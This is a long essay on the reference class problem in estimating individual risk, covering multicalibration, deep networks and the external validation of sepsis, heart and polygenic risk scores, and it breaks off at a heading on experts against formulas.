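It is tempting to settle for something between 67% and 90%. The right answer may well lie outside that range, because scouts and Canadians both pay far more often than the average spectator. The odds of payment are 1 to 99 for spectators in general, 9 to 1 for scouts (891 times higher) and 2 to 1 for Canadians (198 times higher). If scouting and nationality are independent among people who pay, and also among people who don't, the two factors multiply:

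1/99 × 891 × 198 = 1,782.

The odds that Alfred paid are then 1,782 to 1, a probability above 99.9%. But Canadian scouts might be guests of the organisers and get in free, in which case the probability is zero. Canadian scouts are so rare that either answer is compatible with the other rates. To choose between them, we would need to know how being Canadian and being a scout combine, and we couldn't learn that from more data on scouts and Canadians separately.

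### From narrow classes to homogeneous ones

*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) discusses a case in which a prison sentence depended on the choice of comparison group. On 10 December 1991, officers at New York's JFK airport caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, with 427.7 grams of heroin. The evidence showed that he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and the sentencing guidelines required an estimate of the total amount he had smuggled. The court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, which gives about 3.4 kilograms. In effect, this used the narrowest possible comparison group, Shonubi alone. That judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used the amounts found on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK between his first and last trips. Critics asked why the group was not all smugglers at JFK,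 or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors would have been a very different comparison group.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a test for which facts to include. Within a class A, a fact C is relevant to an outcome B if it changes the probability of B, so that P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A). Salmon advised using the broadest homogeneous class, meaning the broadest class within which no further fact is relevant. By this test, Shonubi's day job as a toll collector is irrelevant if toll collectors who smuggle carry as much as other smugglers.

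Sometimes one fact is enough to make a class homogeneous. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so she may have relied on a real frequency. But every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin did not. The share of attendants among people out of uniform was therefore zero, and narrowing that class with further facts about Franklin could not have raised it.

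Nobody can verify that a class is homogeneous when its rate is between 0% and 100%. The condition must be limited to facts available beforehand, because after ten years we can always split people with Ruth's entries into those who had an event and those who did not. There are still too many such facts to check. Twenty-seven yes-or-no facts define about 134 million combinations, roughly twice the population of the United Kingdom, so many combinations would contain nobody. Finite data can show that a particular fact matters, but as Roth and Tolbert note, Salmon's condition covers every possible way of dividing the class, and no finite data set can rule all of them out.

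### Whether one person has a risk

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". Dawid suggests that the figure came from the website of Myriad Genetics, which put the risk for carriers of mutations in two genes at "up to 87%" by age 70. If so, the figure she reported as her own risk was the top of a range for a group.

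Dawid surveys ways to justify such a step. A frequentist would have to regard Jolie and the other carriers as identical in every relevant respect. A subjectivist needs only exchangeability, which means that her probabilities would stay the same if someone shuffled the names. This condition is much weaker, and it is easier to meet when she knows less. A teacher who knows nothing about her students can treat them as exchangeable even though she is sure that some are brighter than others. Once she learns that Karl is one of the bright ones, she can no longer use the class's failure rate as her probability that he will fail.

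To put numbers on Dawid's example, suppose Karl fails 10% of his other exams and 40% of the other students fail Statistics. Either figure could be taken as his risk of failing Statistics. A better estimate would use both, along with the other students' results in their other exams, but the mathematics is difficult. Even letting Karl retake Statistics indefinitely and recording how often he fails might not reveal his true risk. If each failure damages his confidence and each pass restores it, the long-run frequency depends partly on early luck, so it can hardly be a fact about Karl before his first attempt.

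Another idea is to keep adding facts about a person until the frequency of the outcome in the matching group stops changing. Dawid calls the result "deep" risk and sees little evidence that it exists. Such evidence would be hard to find because the matching group shrinks as facts are added, until only the person is left.

Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with forecasts for individuals and asking how group frequencies constrain them. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is right on average, but fails if we check only the odd-numbered days. The strictest version of this test checks every subset of days we could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. If two forecasters with the same information both pass every such test over an endless sequence of days, their forecasts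 must converge.

So frequencies nearly determine the individual forecasts, but only in the limit. We could change the forecasts for any thousand days and the forecaster would still pass. The forecasts also depend on the information available. Someone who knows the wind speed should give different figures from someone who knows only when it rained. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, so there are none to score a forecast against. He would still use forecasts for individuals, provided that the forecaster has a good record over many cases. For parole decisions, he suggests that it may be worth using only a few simple characteristics, because forecasts based on very detailed information are harder to get right. A prisoner could then appeal if the assessment had left out something relevant about him, but he would have to make the case himself.

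Stern (2012), a cardiovascular physician, similarly argues that a patient's estimated risk depends, at times heavily, on which risk factors a score includes, and that adding more factors does not fix this. He reprints a plot of hospital patients' probabilities of death under one intensive-care score, APACHE II, against their probabilities under another, MPM II24. He would rather have doctors rely on clinically important subgroups, for example by deciding on treatment for high blood pressure mainly from the blood pressure itself. That may be good practice, but people with a given blood pressure are also a reference class, so Stern's approach still involves choosing one.

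In a discussion published by the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM, 2014), a clinician doubted that the problem matters much for treatment. The clinician argued that doctors have many patients and decisions based on risk will be accurate on average across all of them, so doctors only need to change how they explain risk to each patient. This is a fair answer about totals, but it doesn't help doctors decide *which* patients to treat if two scores are both accurate on average and select different people.

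Fuller's alternative, in *Epidemiological Evidence*, is for doctors to treat a patient's risk as a credence, a degree of belief. He argues that they commonly treat it as a propensity, a tendency in the patient herself, like fragility in a glass. A doctor who knows only Ruth's entries can reasonably have a credence of 12%, whatever the state of her arteries.

Devanesan replies that, although a doctor who knows only the rate in one group should believe that rate, doctors always know more. According to figures that Fuller himself cites, the risk of a heart attack or stroke varies from under 1% to over 50% across common subgroups, and the doctor's credence has to take all the relevant groups into account. Devanesan gives the example of a patient on two drugs whose separate effects are known. The effects might add up or cancel out, or the combination might do harm. If nobody knows how the drugs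 interact, he writes, there is no rational credence to adopt. That seems too strong, since the doctor still has to do something and a rough guess is better than none. But Devanesan is right that calling the number a credence does not help the doctor find it. He thinks that finding it requires causal or statistical modelling of how the facts combine, which was also missing in Alfred's case.

### Using disagreement to correct two models

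Roth and Tolbert accept that a single case may have no settled probability, but they argue that this arbitrariness does not accumulate when a hospital or insurer uses a model to make thousands of forecasts. If two models fit all the evidence equally well but disagree about a large share of the population, they argue, the disagreement cannot last, because anyone who finds it can use it to refute at least one of the models.

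Let f(e) be a model's probability for person e, and let F(e) be 1 if the event happens to that person and 0 if it does not. The model is consistent with a reference class S, to within a margin ε, if its average forecast in S differs from the observed frequency there by at most ε:

|E[f(e) | e in S] − E[F(e) | e in S]| ≤ ε.

A model is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is consistent with every class in the collection. The classes may overlap, and some may depend on the model's own output, such as "everyone with a forecast of 20%". Ordinary calibration requires consistency only with these output-based classes. At the rodeo, a multicalibrated model would have to give scouts an average forecast of about 90% and Canadians an average of about 67%, but it could give Alfred any forecast.

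Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced multicalibration in 2018, showed how to achieve it. Suppose that a model's forecasts are too high by d on average in a class that makes up a share μ of the population. Subtract d from every forecast in the class. The squared error there was the average of (f − F)², and it becomes

E[(f − F − d)²] = E[(f − F)²] − 2d × E[f − F] + d² = E[(f − F)²] − d²,

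because the average of f − F in the class is d. Across the whole population, the squared error falls by μd². It cannot fall below zero, so a model can need only a limited number of sizeable corrections before it is consistent with every class on the list.

Two models can pass every check so far and still differ by more than ε for at least a share ε of the population. The analyst can divide these people into those for whom the first model gives the higher figure and those for whom the second does. At least one of the two groups contains a share of ε/2 or more of the population. In that group the models' average forecasts are more than ε apart, so the observed frequency cannot be within ε/2 of both, and at least one model fails this new check. Correcting that model for the group lowers its squared error by at least (ε/2) × (ε/2)², or ε³/8. If the models still disagree too much, the analyst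 repeats the process, which must eventually end because each round removes at least that much error.

The invented figures below describe 4,000 women of Ruth's age, with 1,000 in each row. Model 1 uses only cholesterol and Model 2 uses only blood pressure.

| Cholesterol | Blood pressure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| High (Ruth) | Normal | 16% | 8% | 12% |
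| Normal | High | 8% | 16% | 12% |
| Normal | Normal | 8% | 8% | 4% |

Both models are well calibrated. Of the 2,000 women to whom Model 1 assigns a 16% risk, 320 (exactly 16%) have an event, and the same is true of Model 2. The models are also equally accurate, yet their estimates differ by 8 percentage points for half of the women. If doctors offered a statin at a risk of 10% or more, they would select 2,000 women using either model, and 320 of those women would have an event, but only 1,000 women would be on both lists. The clinician in the NEJM discussion answered by citing accuracy on average, but we can't use that to choose between the lists.

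The analyst can detect errors in the rows where the models disagree. In Ruth's row, Model 1 predicts 16%, Model 2 predicts 8%, and the observed rate is 12%. With 1,000 women in the row, chance would rarely produce an error of 4 points, so both models are wrong there. They are also wrong in the third row, where the two predictions are swapped. Changing all four predictions in these two rows to 12% makes the models agree about everyone. Both are still wrong in the top and bottom rows, but the analyst can detect this by repeating an earlier check. Model 1's average for women with high cholesterol is now 14%, while their observed rate is still 16%. If the analyst keeps correcting the old classes and the new ones in turn, both models approach the observed rates in all four rows.

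Ruth's own probability is still undetermined. If someone changed one model's forecast for her alone from 12% to 90%, the average in her row would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no test on 1,000 women could detect. Her own outcome, whatever it was, would be consistent with both forecasts.

The method also works only if at least one model uses the relevant fact. If neither model has a field for an inherited disorder such as Ruth's, both can give 12% to everyone in her row, leaving no disagreement to investigate.

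Roth and Tolbert estimate that making two models that start out reasonably accurate agree to within 5 points for 95% of people, with 95% confidence, would take on the order of 800 rounds of the procedure and 34,000 cases with known outcomes. The number of cases does not depend on how many facts the models use about each person. But the cases must come from the population in which the models will be used, unless a transport formula or something like it justifies using others. In a population of a million, the models could still differ by more than 5 points for 50,000 people, who could include everyone with a condition as rare as Ruth's familial hypercholesterolaemia. Halving both tolerances would take about 11 times as much data.

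### Whether deep networks escape the problem

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes find a suitable reference class by themselves. These models pass data through many layers of simple units, and a training algorithm adjusts the connection weights until the outputs fit known examples. His claim covers only prediction, and mainly data sets with very many features per case.

Buchholz starts from a conflict between Reichenbach's and Salmon's criteria. Each variable added to a statistical model narrows the reference class but leaves fewer similar cases to learn from. A model with too many variables overfits: it fits accidental patterns in its data and predicts new cases badly. Legal scholars and philosophers have proposed using standard statistical methods to choose a limited set of variables. Buchholz objects that when a great many variables matter, these methods avoid overfitting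 only by leaving out some relevant ones, so the resulting class is neither narrow nor homogeneous.

Large networks, however, can often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Belkin and colleagues found in 2019 that as a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises until the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. One explanation is that the usual training algorithm favours solutions with small weights, so features of little use have little influence. Buchholz infers that a well-trained network uses all the relevant features, since otherwise it could reduce its error further, and only the relevant ones, since otherwise a simpler solution would exist. The network's reference class would then be narrow, reliable and, for prediction, homogeneous.

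The "only" seems the weaker half of this inference, because a network can give small, nonzero weights to many features that don't matter. Buchholz himself points out that training may stop short of the best solution and that slight changes to an input can fool some networks. His main example, image recognition, is also favourable, because the pixels of a photograph nearly always determine whether it shows a cat. Ruth's medical record doesn't settle whether she will have a heart attack, and some fact outside the record could easily change the forecast.

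Roth and Tolbert reject Buchholz's argument in a footnote. They cite work by Marx and colleagues and by Black and colleagues showing that equally accurate networks can frequently disagree in their predictions, and call this strong evidence against the argument. If each network had found the homogeneous class for Ruth, they would all give her roughly the same figure.

This reply does not answer everything Buchholz says. He counts a choice of class as a solution if it is well justified and possibly correct, even if it can't be proved correct, and two networks that disagree could both meet that standard. But Alfred's case was a problem because there were two well-justified figures for the same person. If one network gives Ruth 16% and an equally accurate one gives her 8%, she qualifies for a statin under the first figure but not the second, and the networks' accuracy gives her doctor no reason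 to prefer either.

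## Clinical risk scores tested on new populations

Researchers can test each model on patients whose data its developers did not use. Reanalyzing the data that produced both figures cannot settle whether Ruth's risk is 16% or 8%. A test on new patients is called an external validation if they come from a different place, time or group. Researchers have run many external validations of hospital sepsis alarms, heart-risk calculators, and polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants.

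### What can change between populations

Many risk scores have roughly this form:

log odds of the outcome = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts about the patient, the b's are the weights given to those facts, and a sets the overall level of risk. If the outcome is rarer in the new population for reasons outside the score, the baseline rate has changed and a is too high. The score then overstates everyone's risk but still ranks people correctly. If high blood pressure, for example, raises risk more in one population than in the other, a predictor effect has changed and one of the b's is wrong. This can also make the ranking wrong.

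Hospitals can also differ in measurement even when their patients' biology is the same. They may record the same fact differently, or count different patients as having had the outcome. They may also differ in whom they test. The fact that a patient has a lactate result is quite informative in a hospital where doctors order the test only when they are worried, but much less so in one that tests everyone.

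A lower AUC does not show which of these causes is present, and the AUC can fall when none of them is. If every patient on a ward has a 10% risk, a score that gives them all 10% is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, because it cannot rank one patient above another. The AUC can therefore be lower among similar patients even if the formula still works.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. More than half of US hospitals use record software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a formula that uses a patient's record to score their sepsis risk from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the formula on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds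 of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). A case counted as sepsis if it met either the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or a combination of diagnosis codes, signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The AUC was 0.63 and calibration was poor. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Alerts are meant to catch patients whom doctors have not given antibiotics in time, and only 183 of the 843 were in that group.

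Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributes the gap to two differences in measurement. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and it dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the developers had trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh called Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise but did not call its analysis wrong. Another hospital also defined sepsis by diagnosis codes when it tested the model, and found an AUC of 0.83. Much of the apparent drop in performance at Michigan may therefore come from measuring sepsis differently.

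Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked at how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions. They first used the highest score from each of 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They then repeated the analysis, each time excluding more of the later scores. The strictest version used only scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, which was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

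| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score often reflected what doctors already thought.

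Some of the fall occurs because less information exists early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that excluded doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's. The method may have lowered both figures. A patient who never needed such an order could keep receiving scores until discharge, typically after several days, and the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. That could explain an AUC slightly below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Even so, these results provide no evidence that the original model could warn a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis.

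The results also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compares the model's performance at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illnesses in very sick patients. The AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, so the sepsis rate itself cannot be the cause and is probably a proxy for how sick the patients are.

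A predictor's effect can also change, even within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared nine services of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, but in intensive care only 38% did. White cell count and creatinine, both routinely used to detect sepsis, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it in some services. Only lactate did so in all nine. Significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of an association, so these percentages probably exaggerate the difference between services. But fixed-rule scores also discriminated less well in services where their component variables were more weakly associated with sepsis.

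*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled the external validations of Epic's prediction tools. The review covered 22 studies, 34 sites and 2.3 million patients, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, and no tool in the review averaged more than 0.79. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

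### The revised model

The reply has some merit. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which replaces the regression formula with an ensemble of decision trees and lets each hospital retrain it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. It used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and worsening organ function. The new version outperformed the old one at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Counting only scores from before a clinician's first relevant order lowered the new version's AUC by just 0.01 to 0.03.

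| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The column of scores matters most to a hospital about to start using the model. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases, and probably far more. A score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk, and its meaning differs between Michigan and Emory even after local training.

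Wong and colleagues offer several reasons for the differences. The model seems better at detecting infections present on admission than those acquired in hospital, and the two systems with the lowest AUCs supplied data only from specialist referral centres, where sepsis tends to begin later. Laboratory routines also differ, and the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model could produce a score, compared with 10% at Emory. The study excluded these patients.

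Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the sepsis definition on a model's measured performance. They ran a locally trained copy of the revised model silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals around Boston, then compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure (2,366 cases). Because the AUC changed while the patients and scores stayed the same, it is risky to compare AUCs from two hospitals that define sepsis differently, as many published comparisons do.

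Calibration was modest under all three. When Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and treated them as probabilities, predicted and observed risk differed by an average of 5 to 7 percentage points. That is a large error for a condition that affected at most 2.9% of encounters.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test that the first version had failed, and report no significant loss of performance before treatment. But under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Sepsis-3 is also an imperfect target for an early warning, because a model can accurately predict when a patient will meet the definition and still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics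 an average of 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

### Sepsis Watch

Duke University's Sepsis Watch, a neural network in use there since 2018, seems to have generalized much better. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The developers had trained it on North Carolina patients from 2014 and 2015, and the Ohio encounters were from 2020 and 2021. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

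The test changed the place, the years and the type of hospital, but kept other conditions the same. According to the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the researchers reused an existing definition of sepsis, included only patients who came through emergency departments, and followed them for up to 36 hours. Epic's revised model also does best in emergency departments. The definition requires a doctor to have ordered a blood culture, and the evaluation included scores from after that order if the patient had not yet met the other criteria. Some of the high AUC could therefore come from doctors' suspicions, as it did at Michigan. Valan and colleagues measured how well the model ranked patients and how many alerts it produced, but not its calibration.

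Their results also show that AUC is a poor guide to an alarm's usefulness. If each department sets its threshold so that one alert in five is correct, the model catches 76% of sepsis cases at the main Akron hospital but only 27% at a small standalone department, even though the standalone department has the highest AUC of the four. A lower rate of sepsis there would produce this pattern. For example, if an alarm catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis, about 31% of its alerts are correct where 7% of patients have sepsis, but only 11% where 2% do.

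### Heart scores and recalibration

When heart risk calculators have failed on new populations, the most common reason has been a different baseline rate of disease, which is the easiest fault to correct. The Framingham score is based on data from residents of a Massachusetts town, most of them white. *Validation of the Framingham Coronary Heart Disease Prediction Scores* (D'Agostino et al., 2001) tested it on other American cohorts. The score worked reasonably well for black and white men and women, but overstated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women.

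The error was larger in China. *Predictive Value for the Chinese Population of the Framingham CHD Risk Assessment Tool* (Liu et al., 2004) tested the score on a cohort of about 30,000 Chinese adults. For the tenth of men with the highest scores, it predicted a rate of 20%, but the observed rate was 3%. The score still ranked Chinese adults by risk almost as well as a formula derived from their own data.

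Recalibration keeps the ranking and replaces the level. Framingham and the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) calculate risk as

risk = 1 − S₀^h,

where S₀ is the share of people with average risk factors who stay free of disease for ten years, and h is the person's hazard relative to that average. Suppose S₀ is 0.90 in the source population. Someone with twice the average hazard has a risk of 1 − 0.90², or 19%. If S₀ is 0.95 in the target population, the same person's risk there is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%. The analyst needs only the local event rate and the local averages of the risk factors. D'Agostino and Liu and their colleagues both found that this adjustment brought the forecasts much closer to what happened.

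The PCE also overestimated risk in the United States, where it was developed. Rana and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of the Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk Equation in a Large Contemporary, Multiethnic Population*, followed 307,591 Californians without diabetes. Among those with a predicted five-year risk of 5% or more, only 1.85% had an event, although the AUC was a respectable 0.74. The cohorts used to develop the PCE date from decades when heart disease was more common. Treatment complicates such comparisons, because a correct forecast of someone's risk *without* a statin will look too high if the person then starts taking one.

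The American Heart Association developed its PREVENT equations to fix this with newer data. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, derived them from about 3.3 million people and tested them on about 3.3 million others, with AUCs of roughly 0.79 for women and 0.76 for men. But 2026 validations by Au, Li and their colleagues found that the equations underestimated risk for South Asian Californians and for Chinese men. The newer data brought predicted risk closer to actual risk for the average American, but the match still has to be checked in other populations.

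Recalibrating a score can make it less accurate for some patients when the original error is in a predictor's effect. Suppose a score gives a 16% risk to people with diabetes and 8% to people without it, and a town has equal numbers of each. The observed rates are 16% and 4%, so the score is right for people with diabetes and double the observed rate for everyone else. The average forecast is 12% and the average rate is 10%. An analyst who corrects the average by multiplying every forecast by 10/12 gets 13.3% and 6.7%. The score is now calibrated on average, but it is too low for people with diabetes. To fix this, the analyst would have to re-estimate the effect of diabetes, which takes many more local cases than estimating an average.

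### Why an AUC cannot identify the patients a score fails

The AUC is an average over all patients with the outcome. Each contributes the share of patients without the outcome who have a lower risk score, and very different sets of shares can have the same average. If ten patients have sepsis and the AUC is 0.8, each of the ten might score higher than 80% of the patients without sepsis. Or eight might score higher than all of them and two lower than all of them, in which case the score is perfect for eight patients and worse than useless for two.

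Breaking down a model's AUC by subgroup helps, but it can also mislead. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's revised model, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 overall, 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. Despite the higher AUC in the younger group, the model caught only 35% of their sepsis cases, missing 35 of 54, at the alert threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. It caught 67% in the older group. The model ranked young patients with sepsis above most other young patients, but few patients in that age group scored as high as 25. Among the older patients, it raised roughly 2,300 false alarms while catching 369 cases.

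A pooled AUC can also be higher than the AUC in the group that contains most of the cases. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.89 for all encounters. But 68% of those encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. Much of the 0.89 came from separating patients who could go home from those who could not, which doctors can usually do without a score.

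A model's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 by comparing the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis with the highest score during the whole stay of a patient who never had it. They argue that this overstates the model's accuracy, partly because patients without sepsis often leave within hours and so have little time to set off a false alarm. A doctor who sees an alert wants to know whether sepsis will follow soon. When the researchers tested this hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. When they silenced the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53 because an early false alarm could block a later true one.

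Researchers can show that a risk score fails for a group once they have enough outcomes from it, but one patient's outcome cannot show that a stated risk such as 2% was wrong. Breaking the results down into smaller groups therefore would not identify the individual patients for whom the score failed. For a single patient, researchers need a warning before the outcome is known.

### Polygenic scores and genetic distance

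Geneticists have such a warning for polygenic scores. A polygenic score is a sum over many places in the genome where people commonly differ:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … ,

where each x is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and each β is the variant's estimated effect on a trait such as height or cholesterol. Researchers estimate the effects from large samples, most of which consist of people of European descent.

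Polygenic scores lose accuracy in populations other than the one they were trained on. Privé and colleagues (2022), in *Portability of 245 Polygenic Scores*, trained scores on people of north-western European ancestry in UK Biobank, a British research database, and tested them on other participants. Compared with the north-western European group, the scores explained on average 65% as much of the variation in a trait among people of Indian ancestry, 49% as much among people of Chinese ancestry, and 18% as much among people of Nigerian ancestry. All the participants lived in Britain and went through the same assessments, so differences in measurement can hardly explain most of the loss.

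A genetic risk score can lose accuracy in a new population because its predictors' effects change, even if the underlying biology is identical. Most variants in the score don't affect risk themselves but are markers that people tend to inherit along with a nearby variant that does. The strength of that link differs between populations. If a marker's correlation with the causal variant is 0.9 in the training sample and 0.5 elsewhere, the share of the causal variant's effect that it captures, which is the square of the correlation, drops from 81% to 25%. Differences in variant frequency, diet and other environmental factors can reduce accuracy further.

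Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, replaced the ancestry groups with a distance for each person. The calculation starts with the genomes of the training sample. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the few directions along which those people differ most, and each direction is a weighted sum of variants. The researchers apply the same weights to a new person's genome, which gives the person a position on each axis. The genetic distance is the straight-line distance from there to the centre of the training sample:

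d = √[(p₁ − c₁)² + (p₂ − c₂)² + …],

where the p's are the person's coordinates and the c's are the averages for the training sample. Nobody needs to know the person's ancestry, or whether the person will fall ill. A laboratory could print the distance next to the score on the day of the test.

The distance is informative because the estimated effects are most uncertain for combinations of variants that were rare in the training sample. Ding and colleagues define a person's accuracy as one minus the variance representing uncertainty about that person's genetic value, divided by the variance in genetic values between people. The score of someone far from the centre of the training sample depends more on poorly estimated effects, so the uncertainty is larger and the accuracy lower. They trained scores for 84 traits on white British participants in UK Biobank and applied them to 36,778 patients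 in Los Angeles. The correlation between distance and average accuracy was −0.95. Even among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the nearest tenth. Accuracy for the nearest tenth of Hispanic patients was about the same as for the most distant patients of European ancestry, which the ancestry labels alone would not show.

The −0.95 relates distance to the accuracy predicted by a statistical model, not to observed accuracy, and the model assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared distance with the scores' actual errors for people in UK Biobank. Individual errors were extremely noisy, and distance predicted them poorly, no better than socioeconomic measures did. For some immunity-related traits, accuracy fell nearly to zero at moderate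 distances, while for others it declined slowly.

Arithmetic explains much of the noise. Suppose a score explains 10% of the variation in a trait near the centre of the training sample and 5% far from it. Its accuracy halves, but the typical error rises by less than 3%, from √0.90 (0.95) to √0.95 (0.97) standard deviations of the trait. Because the score leaves most of the variation unexplained for everybody, a person far from the centre may get a good forecast by luck, and a person near it may get a terrible one.

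A short genetic distance doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. In *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, Mostafavi and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy also depended on age, sex and social position among people of similar ancestry. The axes used to measure distance describe common variation across the whole genome, so they can miss a rare mutation. If Ruth were at the exact centre of the training sample but had inherited familial hypercholesterolaemia through one rare mutation, her genetic distance would be close to zero, yet a cholesterol score built from common variants could still be badly wrong for her.

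## People who override a formula

Ruth's family history can still reveal a rare mutation that leaves her genetic distance near zero, and her doctor can then override the score. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override in 1954, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) retells it. A sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Keeping the 84% prediction would be absurd, however accurate the equation is for other people.

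Each such fact may be too rare to include in an equation, but there are many of them, and together they could affect a sizeable group. Grove and Meehl accept this but argue that the broken leg is a poor model for most overrides, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast stays at home. When a parole board sets a score aside because a prisoner seems to have changed, both the fact and its connection with the outcome are doubtful.

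Meehl also defended the use of group frequencies when there is no broken leg. A patient who asks how many people die during an operation would not be satisfied if the doctor replied that every patient is unique. Similarly, a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette should choose a revolver with one loaded chamber rather than five, even though he will play only once. These examples are a good reply to the view that statistics have no bearing on individuals, but as Grove and Meehl acknowledge, they do not solve the reference class problem.

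### Experts against formulas

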